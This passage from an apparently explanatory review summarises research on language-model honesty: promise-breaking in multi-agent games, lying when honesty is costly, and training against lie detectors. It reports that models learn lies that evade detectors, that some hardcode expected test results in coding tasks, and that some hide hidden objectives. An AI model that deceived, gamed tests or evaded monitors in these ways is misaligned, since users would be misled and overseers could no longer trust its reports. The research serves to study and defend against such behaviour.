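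However, the researchers had assigned these promises, so the models had not chosen to make them. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.1, to analyze the reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken promises. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. This looks more like choosing the action with the highest payoff without regard to the announcement than like a plan to deceive, although the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the choice.

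*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which the models made their own promises. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

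The share of broken promises ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. In the cases with the most promise-breaking, more than 90% of the broken promises contradicted the private plan the agent had already written. Repetition sometimes reduced promise-breaking sharply.

| Model and game | Promises broken in the first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, shared restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12% to 28% |
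| Claude, contributions to a common fund | 97% to 100% | 8% in the last round |
| GPT-5.2, contributions to a common fund | 97% to 100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| GPT-5.2, shared restaurant bill | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| GPT-5.2, one player must volunteer | 10% | 33% to 38% by the fifth round |

One would expect these falls if a bad reputation harmed an agent, but Shi and colleagues warn that the falls could also come from rules of thumb that the prompts triggered. Reputation also can't explain why GPT-5.2 kept breaking its promises in the restaurant game, where the agents gave one another very low trust ratings.

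Some broken promises harmed nobody. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They each earned 2.99 on average, compared with 2.00 in the equilibrium where everyone orders the expensive meal. If everyone knows about this habit, they take "expensive" to mean "cheap", and the announcement misleads nobody.

Conventions about how to treat announcements can fail when different models interact. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

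Models can also deceive without being told to. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents compete for resources and announce their future attacks. Some agents misled their neighbours even when the prompt did not say that lying was allowed. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal.

### Honesty when it costs money

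Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest had a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The loss ranged from $1,000 to $100,000. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models, as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

When the AI models tested had to answer at once, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as that option became more expensive. Reasoning before answering made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased their honesty further. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

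Yuan and colleagues argue that honesty is the models' more stable default. Rephrasing the dilemma, generating a new answer or adding random noise to the models' internal calculations changed dishonest answers more often than honest ones. The arguments in the written reasoning don't seem to explain the whole effect. When Gemini 3 Flash read a Gemma model's reasoning without the conclusion, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the dishonest ones, which is close to guessing.

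This supports the view that models follow habits, but honesty fell as the user stood to lose more from it, which shows that payoffs matter too. The experiment also measured advice about what a person should do, so the model did not have to deceive anyone itself, and any loss from honesty would fall on the user. A model could recommend honesty to others and still overstate its own chance of success.

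In these experiments, payoffs clearly affected what models said. The offset in the Crawford–Sobel game followed the bias closely, and gpt-oss-120b bluffed more when the current round mattered more. But the same model could be honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another, and changing a prompt's wording could have as large an effect as changing the payoffs. To work out how far to discount a system's claims, a user therefore needs evidence of how it behaves in similar tasks as well as knowledge of its incentives.

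### When a training penalty produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences a model's training. They built 65,000 examples in which a user asks about a fact in the model's instructions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant about recent problems, and the assistant's instructions mention that the app had shown unsuitable content to children.

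The detector looked for signs of deception in the model's internal calculations. The training scheme valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability p, the average value of lying would be

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Lying has a lower value than telling the truth, which has a value of 1, whenever the detection rate p is above one third. In practice, the rate had to be much higher.

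| Training method | Lies the detector caught during training | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model tries out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model learns from a fixed set of answers | 82% | 15% |

The simple calculation fails because some lies are easier to detect than others. The detector reacted partly to wording, so a model that tried many answers could find phrasings that escaped it, and training then reinforced them. With this method, most answers became deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 70%, and nearly all of the lies escaped the detector used in training. The detection rate for lies in the original examples was therefore a poor predictor of how often the detector would catch the lies the model learned to tell.

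A training penalty for lying, unlike the lying cost in Kartik's model, depends on what the detector notices, so rewording a lie can reduce the penalty. The main concern is therefore the lie the detector is most likely to miss, provided the AI model can find that lie during training.

Models that learned from a fixed set of answers had fewer chances to discover lies that the detector would miss. At realistic detection rates, fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive. Keeping a model close to an honest earlier version also reduced deception. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough restriction brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Under the weakest restriction, the model began every answer with the same cautious phrase.

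Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, along with a separate check that is not used in training. In their experiment, raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms only from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, was small and already trained to be honest, and they used fixed rules in place of human judges. Larger models may be easier to monitor, but they could also need fewer training examples to learn which lies go undetected.

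Detectors may also perform worse outside such tests. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that they can be much less accurate on models that have learned to lie through training than on models prompted to lie. It tested how detection changes with model size across 31 models, but only with prompted lies, and it tested no models trained to evade the detectors. If a detector catches 90% of prompted lies but far fewer of the lies that arise in training, using it to penalize lies during training could teach a model to evade it.

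Models can also learn to evade detection when nobody directly rewards lying. *The Obfuscation Atlas* used coding tasks in which a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. Training against a deception detector kept some models honest, while others learned to hide their deception.

### Rewarding admissions of fault

Developers can also train models to admit what they have done. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained a model to acknowledge its own mistakes, then gave it a hidden objective and questioned it about what it was doing. Questioning the model detected hidden objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective.

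People usually believe a confession because it goes against the speaker's interest, but a model rewarded for confessing might also admit to things it hasn't done. The score of 0.98 is reassuring here because it counts false admissions as well as missed ones.

The reward for admitting a fault also has to outweigh any penalty for the fault. If a developer penalises a model for faults it admits, and the penalty is larger than the expected penalty for a concealed fault, further training could teach the model to stop admitting faults. A developer could avoid this by rewarding accurate admissions whatever they reveal, and penalising faults only on other evidence.
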